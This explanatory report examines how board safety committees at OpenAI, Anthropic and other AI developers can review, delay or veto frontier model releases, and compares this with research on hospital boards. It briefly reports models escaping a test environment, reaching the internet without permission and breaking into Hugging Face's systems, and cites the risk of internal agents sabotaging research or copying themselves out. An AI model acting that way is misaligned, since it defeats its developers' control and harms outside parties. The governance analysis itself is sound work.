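# Can board safety committees oversee the release of frontier AI models?

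## How a model release reaches the board

A board safety committee is a small group of company directors whom the full board assigns to oversee safety. Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers have given such a committee the power to review, delay or stop the release of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at the time. The members work part-time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named four members when it announced an independent committee in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024): the head of a university machine learning department, the chief executive of another technology company, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's staff build and test the models, and the company's leadership briefs the committee on the results.

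### Directors, committees and management

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive and can remove them. The chief executive and senior staff, known as management, run the company day to day and prepare what the board reads.

Delaware company law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, and in nearly every large company, managers run the business under the board's direction. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, describes the directors' duty as managing the company or overseeing the people who do.

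Directors are not employees. Shareholders normally elect them and can vote them out, so the chief executive answers to the board, though many chief executives also sit on it. A single director cannot order an engineer to run a test. Directors act by voting, usually by a majority of those at a meeting, and management carries out the decision.

Delaware law lets a board delegate almost all of its authority to a committee, even one with a single member, but the committee has only the powers that the board's resolution or the company's bylaws give it. One "safety committee" may therefore be able to stop a launch while another can only advise on it, and an outsider would need to see the resolution to tell them apart.

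Directors also know mostly what management tells them. Economists call this an information asymmetry, because management knows things relevant to a decision that the committee does not. Under Delaware law, a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees is "fully protected" in doing so. The rule is sensible, since few people would take a part-time seat if they had to redo every analysis themselves. But it leaves a director who honestly believes a reassuring safety report with little legal reason to look for a less favorable one.

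### From training to release

Developers' release processes differ in detail, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one clearly enough to follow. It is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require.

The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text and other data, then refines it, largely through reinforcement learning. This has the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that scores well. Staff can test intermediate versions during training.

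OpenAI then tests the model for capabilities that could contribute to "severe harm" in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and staff set in advance the score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the result is unclear, OpenAI can bring in human experts to attack the model, commission laboratory studies or hire outside evaluators. The automated results go into a Capabilities Report. OpenAI treats any one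 round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users tend to find ways of getting more out of a model later.

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, or restricting who gets access. Staff write a Safeguards Report that sets out the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguard covers each one, how well the safeguards performed, and what risk remains. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This standard has no numerical threshold, so somebody has to judge whether the safeguards meet it.

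At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a release first. It reads both reports and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without it, so the group cannot veto a release or, in the framework's word, "filibuster".

The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model outside the company, with what safeguards and to whom. This decision includes accepting whatever risk remains.

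The framework brings in the board committee only after this. The committee receives "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision, but the framework as written does not require the company to wait for the board's approval. Practice may be stricter. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, referred in court testimony to a "final review" of models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

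After release, the company monitors the model for misuse and failing safeguards, and OpenAI has promised its committee regular reports on that monitoring. How much a committee can still do depends on how the model was released, because a company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

The table marks where a committee could, in principle, enter this sequence.

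| Stage | What there is to read | What a committee could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans for the run, tests of intermediate versions | Ask for evidence before the run continues |
| Capability tests | Capabilities Report | Ask for deeper or outside testing |
| Safeguards | Safeguards Report | Ask which attacks got through, and require fixes |
| Staff review | The staff group's advice and reasons | See disagreement before management settles it |
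| Chief executive's decision and committee briefing | The decision and the risk it accepts | Delay, attach conditions or refuse |
| Release | The plan for who gets access first | Narrow the first group of users |
| Monitoring | Reports of misuse and failures | Require tighter safeguards or withdrawal |

An objection probably causes more disruption the later it comes. Asking for another test at the stage in the second row takes some staff time, but everyone in the room knows that a refusal at the stage in the fifth row may disrupt the launch date and customers' plans and hurt a good deal of pride.

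The sequence can also move quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September, the company reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had concluded Astra did reach the threshold, had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen safeguards, and now judged those safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, with a public *Safety overview* (2026). *Path to Astra* does not mention the board or its committee, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether they were involved.

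### Internal use starts earlier

Developers run a model inside the company, for research or testing, well before they decide whether to release it to people outside. Frontier developers typically use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a committee first hears about a model at the launch briefing, staff may already have relied on it for a month or more.

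This matters because some of the risk arises inside the company, before a model is released. The independent evaluator METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that an AI agent working inside a company could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control, and that a test scheduled for just before release would catch neither. A version of this happened in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, the trouble had started about two months earlier, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. None of these events involved a release decision, so a committee that waited for one would have had no occasion to act.

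Safety frameworks do cover some of a model's development and internal use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes testing that typically takes place during training, before deployment and after it. Under OpenAI's framework, a significant new agent counts as a covered system even if only employees use it, and a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. OpenAI has since gone further, at least on paper. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections.

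Such documents would give a committee something to read much earlier, but it is unclear whether anyone sends them to the committee. Currently, only the first row of the table reliably comes before internal use, and it is also the row furthest from the launch briefing, where a board would normally expect to be consulted.

### What "oversee" can mean

Companies use the word "oversee" for at least three jobs, and a board can do any one of them without the others.

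A board can oversee model releases in three ways. It can set the rules by approving the safety framework, as Anthropic's board does. It can check that staff follow the rules by reading reports, questioning people and investigating failures. It can also decide whether to release a particular model with particular safeguards. Naver, a South Korean internet company, assigns final decisions to "the board (or the risk management committee)", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers.

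Astra shows that deciding cases, checking compliance and setting rules are separate jobs for a board, and that doing one well doesn't settle the others. Under OpenAI's framework, development of a model with Critical cyber capability was supposed to halt until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI labelled Astra Critical without updating the framework to specify any. OpenAI held that the new protections it had built and tested were enough. A board that only decides cases could reasonably have approved the release after looking at those protections. A board that checks compliance would have had to ask whether OpenAI had met its own condition for continuing, and a board that sets rules would have wanted the Critical standard in writing before any model approached Critical capability.

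The jobs also require different things. Directors can take their time approving rules, meeting several times and getting outside advice. Checking requires access to records and someone with time to go through them. To decide a single case, directors have to understand a new model quickly and well enough to disagree with the people who made it.

Few developers' published rules give the board much of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits only three of the twelve developers with board-level risk committee oversight. Even that count is generous, because it includes Anthropic, which has no designated risk committee and sends its safety reports to its board and an independent trust instead. The other nine scored 10% or less on this measure. At most of the companies, the chief executive has wide discretion over whether to go ahead with a release.

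### Why hospitals are a useful comparison

There are too few AI developers, and their safety committees are too new, for anyone to work out statistically which board practices prevent harm. The worst outcomes the frameworks describe have also not happened, so there are no rates to compare.

Hospitals have had a similar problem for much longer. A hospital board is often made up largely of part-time directors with backgrounds in business, law or public life. It is responsible for work such as surgery and intensive care, which most of the directors could not do themselves and where mistakes kill people. The directors rely on reports from clinical staff and managers, who know far more than they do and have their own reasons to want the reports to look good.

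The difference is that hospitals have many patient outcomes to count. Statisticians can adjust a hospital's death rate for how ill its patients were on arrival, which gives its risk-adjusted mortality. Researchers can then check whether patients do better at hospitals whose boards behave in certain ways, such as spending more of their meetings on quality of care.

A hospital board sets policy and watches trends across thousands of patients, but it rarely decides whether one patient should have an operation. Of the three jobs above, evidence from hospitals is therefore much more relevant to rule-setting and checking than to the yes-or-no decision about a single model. A hospital board that misses a bad quarter can also correct course in the next one, whereas a committee that wrongly approves a downloadable model with dangerous abilities may be unable to correct the mistake.

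A committee can change what happens to a model only if several conditions are met. Its powers must cover the stage at which the risk arises, which may be training or internal use. It must receive information while the decision can still be changed, including information that management would rather not dwell on, in reports that make any warnings clear to non-specialists. The directors need time between the report and the launch date, and enough expertise among them to notice missing tests. If they refuse to approve a release, their decision must withstand pressure from a chief executive, investors and staff who all want to release the model. Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a committee that has an unlimited veto but receives only a two-page summary has little basis for refusing a release.

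## What AI developers' boards are allowed to decide

OpenAI's board safety committee can stop the release of a model even if it has met every threshold in the company's rules. Anthropic's board usually sees the safety report after the chief executive has approved it. Most other developers' frameworks give the board little or no role in a release.

A board's powers come from several kinds of document, some much easier to change than others. A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its leaders agree to, but it has far less freedom to change an agreement with a state's attorney general or the charter that sets how shareholders elect directors.

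### OpenAI's committee before the restructuring

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety and security processes. As chief executive, Altman also had the final say over releases, so he was helping to review a process he ran.

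The independent committee that OpenAI announced that September left Altman out and had more authority. It could, "along with the full board", delay a launch "until safety concerns are addressed". It would also approve a new framework setting the criteria a model had to meet before launch. By then the committee had reviewed the criteria and test results for one model, o1.

The announcement did not settle whether the committee could delay a launch if the other directors disagreed. A power to delay a launch until a problem is fixed is also poorly suited to problems that nobody knows how to fix. The promised briefings covered "major model releases", so OpenAI could narrow the committee's work by treating a release as minor. OpenAI could also have withdrawn these arrangements, since they rested on a company announcement.

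### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later controlled a commercial company. In October 2025, it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

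The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in exchange for 20 concessions. California's terms are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed, and Delaware's are in a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain has reviewed both documents.

The SSC is now a committee of the foundation's board, and its only duty is to the foundation's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It oversees the company's safety practices in "model development and deployment". Including development matters because a committee limited to deployment would have had no clear authority over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

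The California memorandum also lets the committee require changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model would otherwise meet the company's thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. Suppose OpenAI's staff conclude that a new model falls just short of the High threshold for biological weapons. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could then release the model without the safeguards that High requires. The committee could still require those safeguards, or stop the release, if it thought the result was too close to the threshold or the tests were too weak.

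Under a separate rule, the directors of the company itself may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions. If holding back a dangerous model would lose OpenAI a lucrative contract, its directors may not count that loss as a reason to release the model, though directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh it against the risk to the public.

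The rule is hard to apply, though. A director could sincerely argue for a fast launch because a less careful rival would otherwise set the pace, or because revenue pays for safety research. Both arguments are about the mission, but they favor the decision a shareholder would probably want, so it would be very difficult for an outsider to tell whether the director had really disregarded profit.

### The approval right that nobody outside can read

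According to Not For Private Gain, the committee also has a contractual right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security". OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

Without those texts, outsiders cannot tell whether a release needs the committee's approval or may proceed unless the committee objects. A right of approval is much better protection against late or missing information, because a launch the committee hasn't heard about has to wait until someone briefs it. If the committee can only halt releases, that launch will go ahead. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, has testified that it formally requested two delays, which shows that it can step in before a launch but not which of its rights it was using.

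It is also unclear which actions relate to safety and security. The definition would determine when the mission-only rule applies and what the committee may approve. Launching a far more capable model presumably counts, but a price cut that multiplies the number of people using an existing model might not. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. A narrow definition would exclude that kind of contract from the committee's review.

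Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The California memorandum lets him attend the company board's meetings as an observer. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Observers can hear how the company's directors weigh a launch, but they cannot vote on it. If they object, they have to use the powers they have at the foundation.

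OpenAI's structure may change again, because the company is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has called on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will continue after the sale.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Employees who prepare a release work from the Preparedness Framework, which does not reflect the agreements. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, six months before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework leaves out the split between company and foundation, the committee's place on the foundation's side, and the committee's power to require safeguards and halt a release. OpenAI had committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would update the framework.

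The agreements presumably prevail where they conflict with the framework. But an employee following the framework would treat the chief executive's decision as the final approval for a launch. If a launch now also needs the committee's consent, the people running the process should be able to learn that from the rules they use every day.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. It wrote this one to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier developers, and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

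The newer framework promises less. Not For Private Gain lists several commitments from the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI left out:

- OpenAI would stop further development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold.
- The Safety Advisory Group would be responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient.
- Outside parties would test models and safeguards. In the newer framework, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".
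- The rules would cover models that only employees use. The newer framework largely covers models released outside the company.

Not For Private Gain calls the second framework a watered-down version of the first and doubts OpenAI's commitment to whatever the second leaves out. A more charitable explanation is that when a broken promise can bring a fine, a company's lawyers will want it to promise only what it is certain to do, and the Preparedness Framework stayed in force alongside the new one. Either way, if management abandoned a safeguard on internal use, the committee could object by citing the agreements and the voluntary framework, but it probably could not point to a breach that carries a fine.

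### How Anthropic decides on a release

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, but it leaves more of the decision to management. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, assigns the decision to chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

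Staff experts first assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers what the company's models can do, what protections are in place, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods. Next, the chief executive and the officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

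Sending directors the internal feedback with the report helps, because they can see criticisms that the final draft may have softened. But a director who agrees with the critics must try to reverse a decision the chief executive has already made.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model release. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, but the duty to inform the board applies to the Risk Report. A model released between two reports could therefore reach customers before the directors receive a full report that covers it.

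The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. Suppose Anthropic had a model that could help a small team build a biological weapon, its safeguards were imperfect, and a competitor already sold an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic might reasonably conclude that withholding its model would protect hardly anyone. But every developer can reason this way about the others, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. The two extra approvals are a sensible check because the argument is so convenient for the company making it.

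Someone still has to judge whether the argument played a major role. Anthropic assigns the Responsible Scaling Officer "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so one of the two people who would otherwise approve the report may also decide whether the board gets a vote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary of an earlier version of the policy by the research organization GovAI, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based on" marginal risk. Read that way, the rule would involve the board and the trust considerably more often.

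Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. A review is compulsory if a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information that outside safety researchers would consider important. Either the board or the trust can declare that the public version omits such information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later. For now, the comments could arrive after the model has gone on sale.

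The board's clearest power is to approve changes to the policy, including changes that loosen it. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board consults the trust before approving them. Five versions took effect between February and July 2026. Before the first of these, version 3.0, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models at acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

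### Anthropic's new board committee

Anthropic's board had no designated risk committee at the time of the twelve-developer review, but it had one by October 2026. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes the release process set out in the company's share prospectus. Before each release, a staff team analyzes the model for capabilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, limit who can use it or keep it from the general public. The board's safety and risk committee, in Sharma's words, "helps oversee" how safe and secure the models are.

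Helping to oversee could range from reading a quarterly summary to approving each launch. The governance section of the Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the committee. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate in the prospectus for such decisions to go to the board.

Anthropic's largest restriction on releases so far came from the chief executive. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Under the policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have decided this without a board vote. The pause is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's management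 will sometimes hold models back, but little evidence about whether the board could make an unwilling chief executive do the same.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's directors could still use their general authority over the company to stop a release, so it matters who chooses them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors of a public benefit corporation balance the public interest against profit, but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic created the trust to supply some of that accountability.

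Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing in November, describes two ways of electing directors. A trust holds a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Shareholders elect the rest in a general vote, in which the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share.

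In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) writes that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of those four seats needs an additional approval, and that the general vote elects the other three. The founders can fill those three seats even if the public shareholders object. Two founders, Dario Amodei and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, are directors.

If the three directors from the general vote backed a release, all four of the trust's directors would have to oppose it to outvote them. They could not do so with a seat empty, and in early October 2026, before the listing, one of the trust's seats had been vacant since May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, notes that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. If the board had split three against three over a release, Amodei, as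 chief executive, would normally have decided.

The trustees have no general vote on releases. They advise the company's leaders on major decisions, particularly those about AI's risks (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the trustees often attend board meetings. The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant in October 2026. Zinner explains that trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither the founders nor other shareholders can simply vote them out.

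When the trustees object to a release and their advice fails, their strongest option is to replace directors. This is a serious power in a long dispute over the company's direction, but it is poorly suited to the last week before a launch, when the trustees would have to find new directors who could understand the case and act on it in a few days.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust. The employees hold a class of shares that votes only on certain matters.

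### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers say much less about their boards. In the frameworks that Google, Meta and Microsoft published in early 2025, internal councils or senior executives make decisions about dangerous capabilities. All three companies, along with xAI, scored 10% or less for board-level risk oversight in the twelve-developer review.

Their boards can still stop a release, since they have final authority over the company. But they would have to take the initiative, because no published rule requires management to bring a model to a board committee before launch. Directors would also have to be willing to confront whoever controls the shareholder votes. Weinberg reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds more than half of the voting power with less than 15% of the shares. He could vote out a director at the next election for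 trying to block a launch he wanted. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June.

### What the scores measure

These scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review from the organization SaferAI that is the most detailed comparison of what developers have promised. The review adapts risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria, and scores each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. It includes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that readers can check them.

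Anthropic came first overall with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. On governance, which covers who decides and who checks them, the median was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would have scored 75%. This was the widest gap in any part of the assessment. One explanation offered in the assessment is that governance may be able to borrow from older industries, while some methods of analyzing AI risk still have to be developed. If so, most developers could improve their boards' role fairly quickly by copying existing practices.

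Many developers lacked other checks besides board oversight. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Most described major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

The study graded companies' texts, and it acknowledges that a company's conduct may differ from what it has written. It also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and another team might have scored some passages differently. The record since then supports the first caution, because reading only the frameworks would give a wrong picture of both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI received credit for board oversight based on a framework that does not reflect the committee's power to halt a release,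 and Anthropic now has a board committee that the governance section of its policy does not mention.

### Who may see, delay and veto

The table draws on the frameworks, agreements and filings. "General authority" means that no specific rule covers releases, but the board could act because it has the final say over the company. The table includes Naver because its framework leaves final decisions to the board.

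| Body | What it sees | Can it delay a release? | Can it veto a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Briefings on major releases, and regular reports before and after them | Yes | Yes, it can halt a release; the text of its separate approval right is unpublished |
| OpenAI's company board | Its own briefings, whose content is mostly unpublished | Yes, by general authority | Yes, by general authority, considering only the mission on safety issues |
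| Anthropic's board | Risk Reports, normally after management has approved them | Yes, by general authority | Yes, by general authority; it must also approve reports that lean heavily on marginal risk |
| Anthropic's board safety and risk committee | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's LTBT | The same Risk Reports, and regular briefings | Not directly, though it can request an outside review | Only by refusing a report that leans heavily on marginal risk; otherwise it must act through the directors it elects |
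| Naver's board or risk management committee | Cases that reach it for a final decision | Yes | Yes |
| Boards of Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (xAI) | Little published | By general authority | By general authority |

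## What studies of hospital boards found

The right to stop a release is useful only if directors who oversee safety well make the product safer. Researchers have been testing the equivalent claim about hospital boards since at least the mid-2000s. In the United States, hospitals whose boards pay close attention to quality of care tend to give better care, and fewer of their patients die. In England, researchers found almost no link between how highly a board rated its own abilities and how safe its patients were, though staff felt safer raising concerns where the board rated itself highly. It is unclear how much of either pattern the boards caused.

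### How researchers measure a hospital's care

Most of the American research uses two measures. The first, a process-of-care score, is the share of patients who received the treatment that doctors agree they should have had. For example, someone having a heart attack should normally get aspirin soon after arriving at the hospital. If 1,000 patients should have had aspirin and 830 did, the hospital scores 83% on that item. Researchers combine the scores for many such items.

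To calculate risk-adjusted mortality, statisticians use records from many hospitals to estimate each patient's chance of dying, given their age, diagnosis and other illnesses. Adding up those chances for one hospital's patients gives the number of deaths to expect if its care were average. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and 80 die, when 100 deaths were expected. That is 0.8 times the expected number. If 7% of patients die across all hospitals, the hospital's risk-adjusted rate is 0.8 × 7%, or 5.6%, compared with an unadjusted rate of 8%.

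Process scores are associated with patient survival. The Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, summarized research on heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia in which patients at hospitals with high scores had 7% to 15% lower odds of death. Where one patient in ten would otherwise die, that means a death rate of between 8.6% and 9.4%. That reduction is worthwhile, but a hospital can follow the checklist and still lose patients for other reasons.

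Death rates measure the outcome people care about most, but they also reflect things the hospital doesn't control, and risk adjustment can correct only for recorded illnesses. A systematic review, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* (2007), concluded that the link between risk-adjusted death rates and quality of care was "largely unreliable".

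### Board practices at 490 American hospitals

*Board oversight of quality* (Jiang, Lockee and colleagues, 2009) matched chief executives' survey answers about their boards to federal data on both measures. The process score combined 20 treatments in four clinical areas. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (Parand, Dopson and colleagues, 2014), a review of 19 studies, set out the results practice by practice. Each pair of figures below gives the result for hospitals whose boards followed the practice, then for those whose boards did not.

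| Board practice | Process-of-care score | Mortality score | Significant link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a quality committee | 83.8% / 80.2% | 6.2 / 7.9 | Yes |
| Sets strategic goals for quality | 82.8% / 80.3% | 6.6 / 7.9 | Yes |
| Helps set the hospital's quality agenda | 83.2% / 80.9% | 6.4 / 7.7 | Yes |
| Has a specific item on quality at board meetings | 83.2% / 78.5% | 6.5 / 8.6 | Yes |
| Uses a dashboard with national benchmarks | Over 80% / under 80% | Under 6.5 / over 7 | Yes |
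| Ties executives' evaluations to quality | 83.1% / 80.4% | 6.6 / 7.6 | Yes |
| Receives reports of corrective action after adverse events | 82.5% / 81.8% | 7.0 / 6.6 | No |
| Takes part in approving physicians' credentials | 82.8% / 81.5% | 6.9 / 6.9 | No |
| Gives new directors an orientation on quality | 82.9% / 81.7% | 6.8 / 7.0 | No |
| Educates directors on quality | 82.8% / 81.9% | 7.0 / 6.9 | No |

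"Significant" means that a gap this large would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real link.

Parand and colleagues do not give a unit for the mortality scores, but they are probably percentages. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency whose staff worked on the research, summarized a 2008 paper by the same team in *Hospital governing boards are actively engaged in quality oversight*. That paper, apparently drawing on the same 2006 survey, gave death rates for six common conditions of 5.4% at hospitals with a board quality committee and 6% at those without, a difference of six deaths per 1,000 patients. If the later figures are also percentages, the 2009 paper found a difference of 17 deaths per 1,000. The two papers covered different numbers of hospitals and may have combined different conditions. Because the estimate nearly triples with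 changes like these, it is a fair guide to the direction of the gap but not to its size.

Boards tend to adopt the six practices with significant links together. In the 2008 results, 91% of boards with a quality committee used a dashboard or scorecard, against 79% of boards without one, and 90% set strategic goals for quality, against 68%. The survey data therefore make it hard to separate what the committee contributes from what the other practices contribute, or from whatever leads a board to adopt them all. AHRQ noted in *Several practices of hospital governing boards are linked to improved quality of care* that hospitals did better still when a senior physician sat on the committee.

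Hospitals that told the board what staff did after an adverse event had a slightly worse mortality score, but the link was not significant. One possible explanation is that hospitals with more accidents have more corrective action to report. Another is that by the time such a report arrives, the patient has been harmed and staff have chosen the remedy, which leaves the directors little to do. The comparison group was also fairly small, since 83% of boards in the 2008 results followed up on corrective action. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because 86% used dashboards and the dashboard link was still significant. The lack of a significant link in one survey is only weak evidence that such reports are useless, and doesn't mean boards should stop asking for them.

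Three members of the team, Jiang, Lockee and Fraser, later studied other practices in *Enhancing board oversight on quality of hospital care* (2012). They found better process scores, lower mortality or both at hospitals that required major new clinical programs to meet quality criteria. Of all the practices in this research, this is the closest to a release decision, because a new activity must meet a standard before it goes ahead. The study found similar links for setting some goals at a "theoretical ideal" level and for requiring the hospital to report its safety performance to the public.

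### From the boardroom to the ward

In *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, Jha and Epstein (2010) ranked hospitals by process scores for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. They then surveyed the board chairs of 1,000 hospitals, including extra hospitals from the top and bottom tenths. Of the 722 chairs who replied, fewer than half rated quality of care among their board's top two priorities.

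At high-performing hospitals, 60% of board chairs said the board considered quality when evaluating the chief executive, compared with 30% at low-performing ones, according to the trade publication HealthLeaders. Boards of high-performing hospitals were also more likely to have a quality subcommittee, review a dashboard regularly, discuss quality at every meeting and spend at least a fifth of their time on it. Comparing hospitals at the two ends of the ranking makes such differences easier to find, but shows less about what an ordinary hospital would gain by changing its practices. Jha and Epstein did not claim to have shown that these practices improved performance, and better chief executives could explain the pattern equally well.

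Hospital boards can affect patients only through managers and clinical staff. Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) studied this link in American and English hospitals in *Hospital board and management practices are strongly related to hospital performance*. According to the findings quoted by Relias Media, hospitals with better care scored higher on management practices such as setting targets and handling staff, and those scores were higher where boards paid more attention to quality and made better use of data on it. These findings are consistent with directors pressing managers to run hospitals better, which benefits patients, but also with good managers bringing quality to the board because they care about it and have good results to show.

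Botje, Klazinga and colleagues studied the same middle step in 155 hospitals in the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Turkey (*Is having quality as an item on the executive board agenda associated...*, 2014). They asked chief executives how often quality performance was on the board's agenda. They also asked each hospital's quality manager about its systems for managing quality, such as infection protocols and staff training, and scored the answers on an index from 0 to 27.

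Hospitals whose boards discussed quality at every meeting scored 2.53 points higher on the index than those whose boards discussed it rarely or never, after adjusting for the country, the hospital's size, ownership and teaching status, and the chief executive's background. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.3 to 4.8 points. Some of this gap would also appear even if these discussions had no effect on the hospital, because one of the index's nine parts is whether the board monitors quality, and a board that puts quality on every agenda will tend to score well on that part.

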